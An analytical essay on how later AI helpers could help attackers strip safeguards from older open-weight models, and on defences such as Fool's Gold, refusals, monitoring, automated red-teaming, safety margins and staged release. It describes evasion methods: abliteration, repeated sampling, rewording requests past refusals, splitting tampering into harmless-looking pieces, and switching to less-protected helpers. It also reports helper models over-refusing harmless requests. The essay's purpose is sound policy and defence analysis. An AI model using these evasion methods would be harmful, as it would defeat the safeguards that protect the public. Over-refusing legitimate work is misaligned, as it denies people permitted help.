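When the helper is itself an open-weight model with weak safeguards, an attacker usually has little reason to attack older weights, because they can remove the helper's safeguards and ask it directly. Open-weight models are now strong enough to make this realistic. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a model like that has little reason to undo a weaker model's safeguards for cyberattacks.

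Old weights could still be useful to an attacker if they held knowledge, such as hazardous biology, that the newer model's developer had filtered out of its training data. The attacker could then use the older model for that knowledge and the newer one for planning or software. Jones and colleagues suggest that models with different information or tools could complement each other in this way, but they tested only models that differed in ability and refusal training.

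Specialised models are another exception, because a newer general-purpose model may not replace them. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives the example of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on genetic sequences, which researchers have used to design a virus that infects bacteria. A newer biological model might still make Evo 2 redundant.

The essay also points out that the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch limits the value of any safeguard. If breaking the safeguard costs more than that, an attacker with the money and skill would train a new model instead. The essay puts the training cost of Evo 2 at about $10 million and estimates that better hardware and algorithms together cut such costs by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $135,000 in three years. With hardware improvements alone, it would still be about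 $3.6 million. These figures leave out the data and expertise needed for training, so the true limit is higher.

### A helper that refuses to assist

Some closed models might refuse to help with tampering, even when the attacker doesn't ask for dangerous information. If no other model were good enough to help, the attacker would have only published tools and their own skill. An old safeguard that those tools couldn't break would then keep much of the strength it had at release.

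Such a refusal would be difficult to enforce. Businesses and researchers routinely fine-tune models, and much of the code for a fine-tuning attack looks the same as the code for a harmless project. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a company has to distinguish people looking for software flaws to fix them from people who want to exploit them. A company that refused every suspicious-looking request would lose many legitimate customers, and an attacker could still avoid refusal by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts.

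The attacker could also wait for an open-weight model that can do the work a closed model refuses to do. The closed model's refusal therefore protects old weights mainly during the months before such a model exists. It matters less when the old model is protected only by refusal training, because a packaged tool or a public copy with that training already removed is usually enough.

### Privacy, offline use and cheaper hardware

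An attacker who fears detection might accept a weaker model to run it privately. The largest models are harder to run this way because, as NTIA notes, they are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests can have more effect.

Large new models need far more memory than small old ones. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, a common level of compression, the weights need about 1.4 terabytes. At the same compression, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 gigabytes, and an 8-billion-parameter model about 4. For someone with a single desktop computer, a small old model may therefore be a better option than the strongest new one.

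But developers also publish new small models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched frontier performance within a year. Hardware that improves 1.4 times over the same period makes a given amount of computing only about 29% cheaper. Cheaper hardware will gradually let more people run large old models, but smaller models of similar ability will often arrive sooner. Although privacy is a strong reason to choose open weights over a closed model, it is a weaker reason to choose old weights over new ones.

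An attacker may also keep using an old model because they already have a working copy and don't have to download anything, learn new software or trust another stranger's upload. For a task the old model can do, that convenience might outweigh a newer model's better performance, but it would seldom justify an expensive attack on a safeguard.

### If open releases stop or become better protected

Old weights would become much more important if attackers could no longer expect a steady supply of capable, poorly protected new models. The argument below is an inference from comparing the options, because no study seems to have tested it.

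Some companies appear to be withholding the weights of newer models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API, although both companies had published the weights of earlier models. But Mozilla reported in September that a major US developer had returned to open weights over the summer, and that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

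If developers stopped releasing capable open-weight models tomorrow, the best ones from 2026 would remain the best that anyone could download, while closed models continued to improve. Attackers would have more reason to study the old weights, and they could use better closed models to generate more useful training data for them. Most of these old models probably rely on refusal training, which people have already removed from many of them, so closed models would help attackers more by improving the old models' abilities than by breaking their safeguards.

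A stop could still reduce the overall risk. Attackers would turn to old weights because they had nothing better, and their open helpers would stop improving. Closed models' safeguards would also matter for longer than three to seven months, because no open-weight equivalent would follow. The old weights would become more dangerous than they are today, but probably less dangerous than the new open models attackers would otherwise have had.

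The outcome is harder to predict if developers keep releasing open-weight models but protect them better. Suppose every developer begins to filter hazardous biology from the training data. At first, an attacker could choose between a capable new model that lacks this knowledge and an older, less capable one that has it. The older models would limit what the filtering achieved, especially if a helper model could improve them or an attacker could use them alongside newer ones.

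Over the following years, the unfiltered models might become too weak for the most demanding tasks. The early filtered models would be old by then, and an attacker might have no easier target. Their resistance to attacks aided by newer AI models would then matter far more than that of today's refusal-trained models, which attackers can replace with other models or download with the refusals already removed.

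This would require nearly every capable developer to take part. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A single strong, unfiltered release would again give attackers an easier option, leaving them little reason to break the safeguards on older weights.

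## Defences against attackers with better tools

Any defence can fairly be judged by what it makes an attacker need more of (data, search, skill or computing) and whether a better helper model would reduce that need again.

Hardening refusal mainly makes attackers search longer for an edit that works. The developer makes refusal harder to find in the weights, so the standard edit fails. The simple attacks on SEAM and TAR suggest that this search is often short. In one newer defence, the developer plants a decoy signal so that abliteration removes the decoy and leaves the refusals intact. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that attackers who adjusted their measurements to this defence still succeeded 65% of the time.

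Unlearning also makes attackers search longer for a working attack, but an agent can reduce that work. Filtering makes them replace the text that was removed from the training data. A helper model could write that text, but the attacker would still have to check it, so filtering should hold up best of the three defences, at least until helper models can write reliably about the filtered subject.

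### A model that gives wrong answers after an attack

Fool's Gold, a defence that Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published in August 2026, also relies on answers being hard to check. He assumes attackers will manage to remove a model's refusals, and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. The released model should refuse dangerous requests and handle ordinary ones as before. Once someone has abliterated it, it should answer dangerous requests fluently and in detail but get something critical wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps.

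During training, software simulates the attack by applying abliteration to the model's internal activations, and the model learns to give false answers in that state. Other training examples, without the simulated attack, keep its refusals and ordinary behaviour close to those of the original model. In a second stage, the developer attacks the current version, collects its answers, and trains it to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

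An experiment with a harmless phrase shows that training can make a behaviour appear mainly after a model has been attacked. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce the phrase in response to certain prompts. After training under simulated abliteration, the model produced it in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% after one. After ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

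He then applied the full defence to eight models from five families and asked them hazardous questions about chemistry and biology. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The table gives the share of answers with such a flaw after abliteration.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
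| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |

Seven models passed the preset threshold of 40%. Qwen3.5-9B failed, giving barely more flawed answers than it did without the defence. The result for gpt-oss-20b is weaker than it looks, because the model was often wrong even without the defence. On a fresh set of 100 questions, the defence raised the model's rate of fatal flaws by only 13.5 percentage points.

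These estimates probably all overstate the defence's effect. A human expert confirmed 86% of the AI judge's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but also found fatal flaws in many answers the judge had passed. Adjusting for the expert's judgements roughly halves the estimated effect, though it remains positive for the models in the audit.

Russinovich argues that a source that is often wrong loses its value to attackers who can't tell which answers are wrong. How much value it loses depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose attackers can check an answer only by trying it, which costs $10,000, and every answer without a fatal flaw works. They would spend about $12,000 on average to find a working answer with the undefended Qwen3-14B, and about $99,000 with the defended version. With Qwen3.5-27B, the defended version has an error rate of 51%, which would raise the average cost only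 from about $11,500 to $20,300.

### Recovering correct answers by repetition

Attackers can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct value for one step 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong values. Each wrong value then appears only 7% of the time, so the attacker will pick the correct one. If most of the wrong answers give the same value, the attacker will pick that value instead. The training examples in Fool's Gold therefore repeat the same error for each question.

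To test this, Russinovich collected 64 answers to each question, used an AI model to find the most common value for each critical detail, and combined these into a procedure. Each test had only 24 questions. The method recovered a fully correct procedure for two of them (8.3%) with Qwen3-14B, six (25%) with Gemma-4-31B and 15 (62.5%) with Qwen3.5-27B. For most of the other models, the method was too unreliable, even on the undefended version, to allow a comparison.

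The defence of Qwen3.5-27B failed against this attack. All 13 procedures that won a clear vote were correct, so the attacker could tell which results to trust. Qwen3-14B was much more misleading. In a larger test with 74 questions, 15 procedures won a clear vote, and 10 of them contained a false critical detail.

### When the attacker has another source of information

All these results assume that the attacker has no independent source of correct information. A later helper model could be such a source. It might rank the old model's answers, check their details, or supply correct details itself.

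Using GPT-4.1 to pick the best of four answers achieved little on Qwen3-14B, where the answer it chose was free of fatal flaws at most 18% of the time. GPT-4.1 did better on an earlier defended version of Qwen3.5-122B, recovering about half as many sound answers as it did without the defence. It dates from April 2025, so a current model that knows the subject might choose much better.

Checking helped the attacker more. Russinovich gave a simulated attacker a perfect checker, which could confirm or reject a value but not suggest one. Without it, an attacker who accepted only clear votes got a fully correct procedure for 4.2% of the Qwen3-14B questions. Checking half of the critical details raised this to 16.1%, and checking all of them raised it to 41.7%. Perfect checking couldn't recover every detail, because for 20 of 100 details the model never gave the correct value in 64 attempts.

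A helper that can supply the missing values removes that limit. In another test, Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on unchecked answers that an abliterated public model of a different family gave to 100 hazardous questions. The share of answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical details that the attacked model got right rose from 16% to 38%, still below the undefended version's 53%.

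The gain came from the information in the new answers. The same training also left the undefended model with 38% of details right, well below where it started. Fine-tuning the defended model on harmless text made its answers vaguer, which reduced the number of fatal flaws, but it got no more details right. Fine-tuning it on deliberately false answers brought no improvement.

An attacker with a well-informed open model could skip the repair and ask that model directly. It is harder to defend against a closed helper model that refuses dangerous questions but still confirms ordinary-looking details. Russinovich says he hasn't measured attacks that check facts by looking them up or asking a second model.

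Attackers may not need to edit the weights. The false answers appear only after tampering, so the defence does nothing against a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the model's refusals. In a test on the defended but unedited Qwen3-14B, jailbreaks worked 98% of the time, and only 19% of the answers had fatal flaws, about the same as without the defence. This may be a bigger weakness than repeated sampling, because a model that resists today's jailbreaks could still be vulnerable to one that an agent finds two years later.

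Fool's Gold also cannot protect models that are already public, because attackers can use the original weights. For new models, the defence would put some innocent people at risk. Someone who downloads an altered copy for harmless reasons could get confident falsehoods without warning, and a wrong procedure can be more dangerous than the right one. An audit flagged 6.9% of the defended models' answers as potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the answers that undefended models got wrong on their own. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

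### Making the helper refuse

Attackers depend heavily on the later model's help, so its developer could try to limit that help, most directly by having the model refuse to assist with tampering.

Some evidence suggests that refusals can stop open requests for help with an attack. Anthropic's Anvil system uses Claude to search for weaknesses in the safeguards of other models. When Anthropic left Claude's own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, and 85% at the first request, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Anvil's requests were probably easier to recognise than the ordinary-looking code of a fine-tuning attack.

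A small change in wording can get past a model's refusal. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which Anthropic's Fable model refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems, but complied when asked to "fix this code". An agent that can rephrase a request hundreds of times would quickly find such wordings.

Stricter safeguards also refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes programs that screen a model's requests and answers. The first version refused far too many harmless requests, while a later one added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Suppose a tampering detector wrongly flagged 0.38% of harmless fine-tuning requests and caught 90% of malicious ones. Among a million requests, 100 of them malicious, it would catch 90 attacks and wrongly flag about 3,800 harmless requests, so only about one flag in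 43 would be correct. That might be tolerable if flagged requests were reviewed, but much less so if the accounts were closed.

Safety researchers already run into these refusals. Russinovich wanted models from other companies to check GPT-4.1's verdicts. In two attempts, Claude models completed only 64% and 42% of the judgements because their safeguards blocked the rest. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse made it harder to measure whether a safeguard works. Exempting researchers would help, but the provider would have to decide who qualifies as a researcher.

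Attackers can also switch to a less protected model for part of the work. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts reported getting past the safeguards on 11 combinations of task and model. In nine of them, 智东西 reports, the experts had used a less protected helper model to write or run the attack code. Anthropic didn't count these nine because it wanted to know whether the protected model would do the whole job. A real attacker wouldn't need one model to do everything, and could use an open model as the helper.

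### Checking who is asking

Identity checks make the most sense where the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Companies already use them in a limited way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* mentions exempting trusted users from its classifiers. In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful work partly by who is doing it and with what authorisation. It planned to have Fable 5 block high-risk work, such as developing exploits, until it could limit access to people it trusts. Until then, professional testers who routinely do such work had to do it without the model.

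For older open-weight models, such checks would be most useful in sensitive areas of science. The best AI model for writing accurate text about a subject filtered out of an older model's training data may be one that only approved scientists can use. Checks on that kind of work would affect far fewer people than checks on everyone who fine-tunes a model.

Approval can fail to keep attackers out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's outside vendors could use models without the biological safeguards. Anthropic found that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even fairly basic attackers, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. An attacker may find it easier to get an exemption from strong technical safeguards than to defeat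 them.

A real scientist may also have bad intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* adds that covert accounts had used US proxies and tried to evade identification and regional blocks. Providers therefore have to watch what approved users do as well as check their credentials. Requiring approval may also shut out honest researchers who work outside large institutions or in countries a provider doesn't serve.

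### Watching for bulk data collection

Refusals and identity checks can both miss someone who asks only harmless questions. A provider could have noticed Kaunismaa and colleagues gathering their harmless chemistry answers only by looking at the questions together, for instance by spotting thousands of similar questions that covered a field systematically.

The collection of answers can be quite small. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 5,000 harmless chemicals in most of their experiments. A company that tests a chemistry product or writes exercises for students could easily ask that many questions, and an attacker could spread them over several accounts, so volume alone is a poor sign of an attack. A provider might do better to look for answers that seem designed for training another model, but many researchers collect such answers legitimately, including people who study unlearning and filtering.

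Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain their data, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Such a system can detect a request that looks dangerous by itself, but a provider would need to keep some lasting record, even if only a summary, to notice a collection that builds up over months.

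Providers are trying to get better at finding such patterns. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates activity across many users and conversations with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks. If the system can also detect data collection, attackers will have more trouble getting large amounts of good text from the best closed models. They could still use an open helper model without anyone seeing the requests. Monitoring therefore protects older open-weight models only to the extent that closed models write better training data than open ones.

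### Using the same AI before release

Defenders can use capable models too, and before release only they have access to the model they are protecting. Anvil is the best-documented example of automated attacks used for defence. It runs many Claude sessions in parallel, each of which sends requests to the protected model and adjusts its approach based on the replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies.

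Anthropic compared the system with human testers who, between April and September 2026, had tried to get past its biological weapons classifiers for rewards. Both worked on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system did better on 23 of the 24 combinations and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers took weeks to months.

In another test, Anvil looked for ways to make protected models reveal their hidden reasoning. 智东西 reports that it succeeded after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. Humans still found strategies that Anvil missed. When Anthropic sorted the strategies from the biological tests into 54 groups, 30 came from both, 18 only from humans and 6 only from Anvil. Anvil's own strategies scored higher on average, but a developer who relied on it alone would have missed a third of the known approaches.

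The same tests show that a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how much a defence has improved. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, the share of recorded attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, an almost eightyfold drop. But Anvil, which adapted its attacks, needed only about three times as many requests for half of its sessions to succeed (9,003 instead of 2,631 on Opus 5.5, and 3,764 instead of 1,254 on Fable 5.1).

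Anvil succeeded more often when it used a stronger Claude model, so a safeguard that passes today's tests may fail against an attacker using a later model. Anvil attacks through requests and doesn't edit weights, so its success rates don't carry over to tampering. To test safeguards against tampering, a developer of open-weight models would need a similar system that could also fine-tune and edit the model.

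AI can help with repairs as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain other models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including giving in to jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents always had a defined target.

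In a November 2026 experiment, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) applied this idea to an abliterated version of Gemma 4 12B, one whose refusals someone had already removed. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 12 hours and a server with one graphics processor. It wrote examples of good behaviour, trained the model on them, checked the result on 338 practice questions and tried again. The version it finally chose was trained on 1,098 different conversations. The researchers then tested that version on 337 questions they had kept back, and had another model grade each answer three times.

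| Version of Gemma 4 12B | Gradings that found harmful help | Gradings that found refusal of a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Abliterated | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| After the agent's training | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The agent's version gave less help with harmful requests than Google's official release, but it refused harmless requests three times as often. It refused 7.2% of them, which exceeded the researchers' limit of five percentage points above the abliterated model's rate. The practice questions and the final ones came from the same two public test sets, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar requests. The researchers also left out biology and medicine to avoid triggering safeguards, so the experiment didn't cover some of the most dangerous subjects.

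An agent can restore a modified model's refusals in half a day, which helps people who want to use or host the model safely. It doesn't make those refusals harder to remove. Skye and Eam didn't try to abliterate the new version, but ordinary abliteration would probably work on it. An attacker can also keep using the copy without refusals. The more useful lesson for developers is that an agent can test and revise a safeguard dozens of times before release, if they also let it attack the weights.

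### Acting on what people learn after release

Testing a closed model after release can still protect its users. US and UK government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen its defences. Once a provider installs an improved classifier on its servers, every later request goes through it, so attackers have to start searching again even if they had a method that worked the day before.

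If the number of requests an attack needs halved each year as helpers improved, the threefold increase that Anthropic measured would be gone after about 19 months. Within that time, a provider can use the same helpers to find and fix the next weakness, but a developer of open-weight models can use them only to protect its next release.

Hosted models also leave records that a provider can search again later. The Next Web reports that after Anthropic discovered its contractors' conversations had gone unmonitored, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read through the messages they had sent. A better model can find misuse that nobody noticed at the time, and the provider can then close the accounts involved. Developers can't search for misuse of a downloaded model this way, because it sends nothing back to them.

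Hosted models are still vulnerable. Anthropic acknowledges it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers, and closing an account doesn't retrieve answers an attacker has already saved. But a provider that learns of a serious weakness can fix it before anyone publishes the details. With open weights, people who publish a new attack can warn developers and help them protect later models, but the attack will keep working on every old copy that has the same weakness.

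## How release decisions can allow for later attackers

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can test the model only with the tools available at the time. OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker retrained it to do harm. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew machine learning well, could collect specialised data, and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could give an existing one a lot of further training. To simulate this attack, the researchers trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards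 a model's better attempts.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on public and internal datasets while it browsed the web. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits flaws in a practice system to find hidden text.

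The main comparison was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both fields. In biology, a High rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The team also tested three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model stayed below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

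Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High capability level in either field. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated how much gpt-oss would add, because the team didn't retrain the other models.

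### What the test could not cover

The study is good evidence about attackers in August 2025. Few of them could have matched OpenAI's training system, so the test probably overestimated what most of them could do. But the researchers say they may have underestimated the best attackers, because their datasets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

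The team used OpenAI's o3 to write some of the biology exercises and an internal precursor of o3 to produce worked solutions for the cybersecurity training. The solutions did not improve the trained model's results. Most of its cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon.

However, o3 wasn't OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as "High" in biology. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test with o3 as the helper can't show what an attacker could do to the same gpt-oss weights with a model like Astra.

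Some of the 2025 findings may become outdated sooner than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not necessarily a well-resourced group working offline. A later agent that could run the attempts and discard the failures would make repeated attempts more practical. The model's limits in biology might last longer if they come from its size.

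Other developers have published little that compares with this. Casper and colleagues' survey found no other such test among popular models up to October 2025. The closest since then seems to be a July 2026 test by the American AI company Thinking Machines of its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and then ran its tests for dangerous capabilities. The altered versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already offered.

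That account covers removing refusals. It doesn't describe a second stage like OpenAI's, in which the developer trains the model to be better at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores for the altered versions. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes these versions as a way to estimate the ability the model would have without safeguards. They give less evidence of how much ability an attacker could add, which is where help from a later AI model would matter most.

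### Testing with the strongest helper available

A developer can at least make sure that its test isn't out of date on the day of release. The helper in the test should be the best model available, without its own safeguards, and it should perform every task an attacker might use it for. A company that also builds closed models can use one it hasn't released yet, which gives it some months of foresight.

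Smaller developers don't have that option and would have to use public models whose safeguards block part of the work, as happened when Russinovich tried to use Claude models as judges. A government institute or a larger company could run the test for them, but the developer would have to hand over its unreleased weights.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers state six attributes of the assumed attacker before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Like the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, this makes it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. For old weights, a developer would also need to state which helper models the attacker can use, because someone who starts a two-year project in 2029 will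 have different tools from someone who starts it in 2026.

Even a well-specified test with the best current helper shows only what attackers can do now. To draw conclusions about later attackers, the developer needs to estimate how much the results will change.

### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a model's test score and the level it considers too dangerous to publish. To allow for later tools, the margin should cover the improvement that attackers might gain while the weights are still worth attacking:

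highest acceptable score at release = danger threshold − (expected gain per year × years)

Suppose a developer measures dangerous capability on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets the threshold at 60. Its new model scores 48 after the strongest attack the developer can carry out, so the developer would publish the model if it didn't require a margin. The table shows what happens if the developer wants the model to stay below the threshold for three years. All the figures are invented.

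| Assumed gain per year | Margin for three years | Highest acceptable score | Decision for a model at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 | 54 | Publish |
| 5 points | 15 | 45 | Hold back |
| 8 points | 24 | 36 | Hold back |

The margin also depends on how many years it covers. If the developer expects attackers to move on to better open models after two years, the margin at 5 points a year falls to 10 points. The highest acceptable score then rises to 50, and the developer can publish.

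Test error can reverse that decision again. If the measured score could be 4 points too low, the developer should subtract another 4 points from the limit, lowering it to 46.

If a model's score is too high, the developer could filter the training data instead of holding the model back. Suppose filtering lowers the score to 35. At 5 points a year, the filtered model would reach 50 after three years, comfortably below the threshold. But a filtered model might gain faster than an unfiltered one, because a helper has more missing knowledge to restore. If it gained more than about 8.3 points a year, it would still cross the threshold within three years. The developer therefore has to estimate the rate for the model it plans to publish.

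Nobody has a reliable figure for that rate. The nearest thing to a measurement is Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, in which newer teacher models kept improving the same student model, but it covered only one area of chemistry and used models without working safeguards. A developer could estimate the rate itself by attacking one of its old models with helper models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in turn. If the score rose by 3 points and then by 6, it would be hard to justify assuming a rise of 2 points a year for the next model.

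A straight line is also a crude forecast, because gains may level off as a small model reaches the limit of what it can learn, or jump when someone discovers a new method. A margin based on average progress offers little protection against a jump.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer replace some of these guesses with measurements. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a limited group using the model on the company's servers, widens to monitored public use, and may end with open weights. In between, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's servers but not download it. The provider keeps its usual controls over a model hosted this way, though Thinking Machines sells such a service and so has a commercial interest in recommending it.

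In the example above, suppose the developer assumes a gain of 5 points a year and decides to host the model for the first year. It then repeats the attack with the best new helper. If the score has risen from 48 to 50, two more years at that rate would bring it to 54, and the developer can publish the model. If the score has risen to 56, the developer can keep the model on its own servers.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so if a developer waits a year to publish, users may have moved to a newer model by then. Thinking Machines acknowledges that stages must move quickly for defenders' findings to stay relevant. A shorter first stage reduces this risk but may end before a much better helper appears.

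Monitoring during the early stages will also miss patient attackers, who have good reason to wait until the weights are released. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a trial stage usually won't want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Unrestricted training may reveal more misuse, but it also gives attackers a more useful service during the trial.

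Other arrangements keep part of a model under the developer's control. In a split deployment, the user runs some of the model's layers and the developer's servers run the rest. Hardware locking ties a model to approved machines. With homomorphic encryption, the user runs an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, existing encryption systems are practical only for models with at most tens of millions of parameters, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the hidden layers of a large split model. More capable AI helpers might also make that reconstruction easier.

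The developers of the ten language-model families in the survey reported no staged releases. They may have run private trials without documenting them, but outsiders have little evidence to learn from so far.

### Retesting old weights when new helpers appear

After release, a developer or an outside group can keep attacking the published weights with new helper models as they come out. The most informative design changes only the helper and keeps the target and tests the same, so that any difference in results comes from the helper. A second run should let the new helper choose its own approach, since its main advantage may be finding attacks the first testers didn't consider.

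*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) already provides software that removes a model's refusals and measures what it can do afterwards. The score is the share of dangerous-knowledge questions the model answers correctly, multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model that gets 70% of the questions right but complies with only 5% of requests would score 3.5%. If an attack raised compliance to 95%, the score would be 66.5%. In the paper's tests on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger models scored higher once their refusals were removed.

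If an old model already complies with nearly every request, a newer model used as a helper can raise this score only by improving the old model's knowledge. The program doesn't test that yet. Its two attacks both target refusals, and its datasets are deliberately small. Testers would have to add the helper and check whether the old model's new answers were usable, since the score relies on multiple-choice questions.

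Nobody could retest every published model this way, so it makes sense to start with widely downloaded models that scored close to a danger threshold at release, and with specialised models that have no newer replacement. Somebody also has to pay for the retesting, and three years after publishing a model, a company may have lost interest in it or closed down.

Retesting can't bring back the weights, but a bad result can still be useful in several ways:

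- **Warning others.** Firms that built products on the model could switch to another one, and security or biosecurity agencies could prepare for misuse. Since no patch will reach the existing copies, testers may do better to publish the result and share the method privately.
- **Changing hosting.** A website could stop offering the download or limit it to verified users, and companies that run the model for customers could add filters. However, Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove all the models that break their rules. Hidden marks in the weights could help to trace copies, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks and safeguards, notes that fine-tuning and other changes can weaken or remove them.
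- **Strengthening outside protections.** If an old model becomes more useful for biology, governments can tighten controls on laboratory equipment, precursor materials and sensitive databases. Özcan and colleagues recommend all of these. The controls would help against other models as well, which makes them worth having even if the retest exaggerates the danger.
- **Informing the next release.** A developer that knows how its old safeguard failed can test the new model against the same attack. It can also revise the yearly gain it assumes in its margin.

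The last benefit depends on developers acting on what they learn. In May 2026, the research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. A jailbreak is not tampering, but the case shows that a publicly known weakness can survive into a newer model.

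### What official and independent bodies ask for

The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. Its safeguards team considers it especially important to select training data carefully and to give auditors full access to the model. The institute also recommends staged deployment and checks on who is using a model, and it lists keeping a high-risk model's weights closed as a strong defence. Its post doesn't mention attack methods that appear after release or suggest a safety margin to allow for them.

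The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, focuses more on how models are released. In its report, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open, while approved researchers could download riskier ones or work with them in a closed environment, much as they do with sensitive medical data. Models that would be unsafe at every tier shouldn't be released at all.

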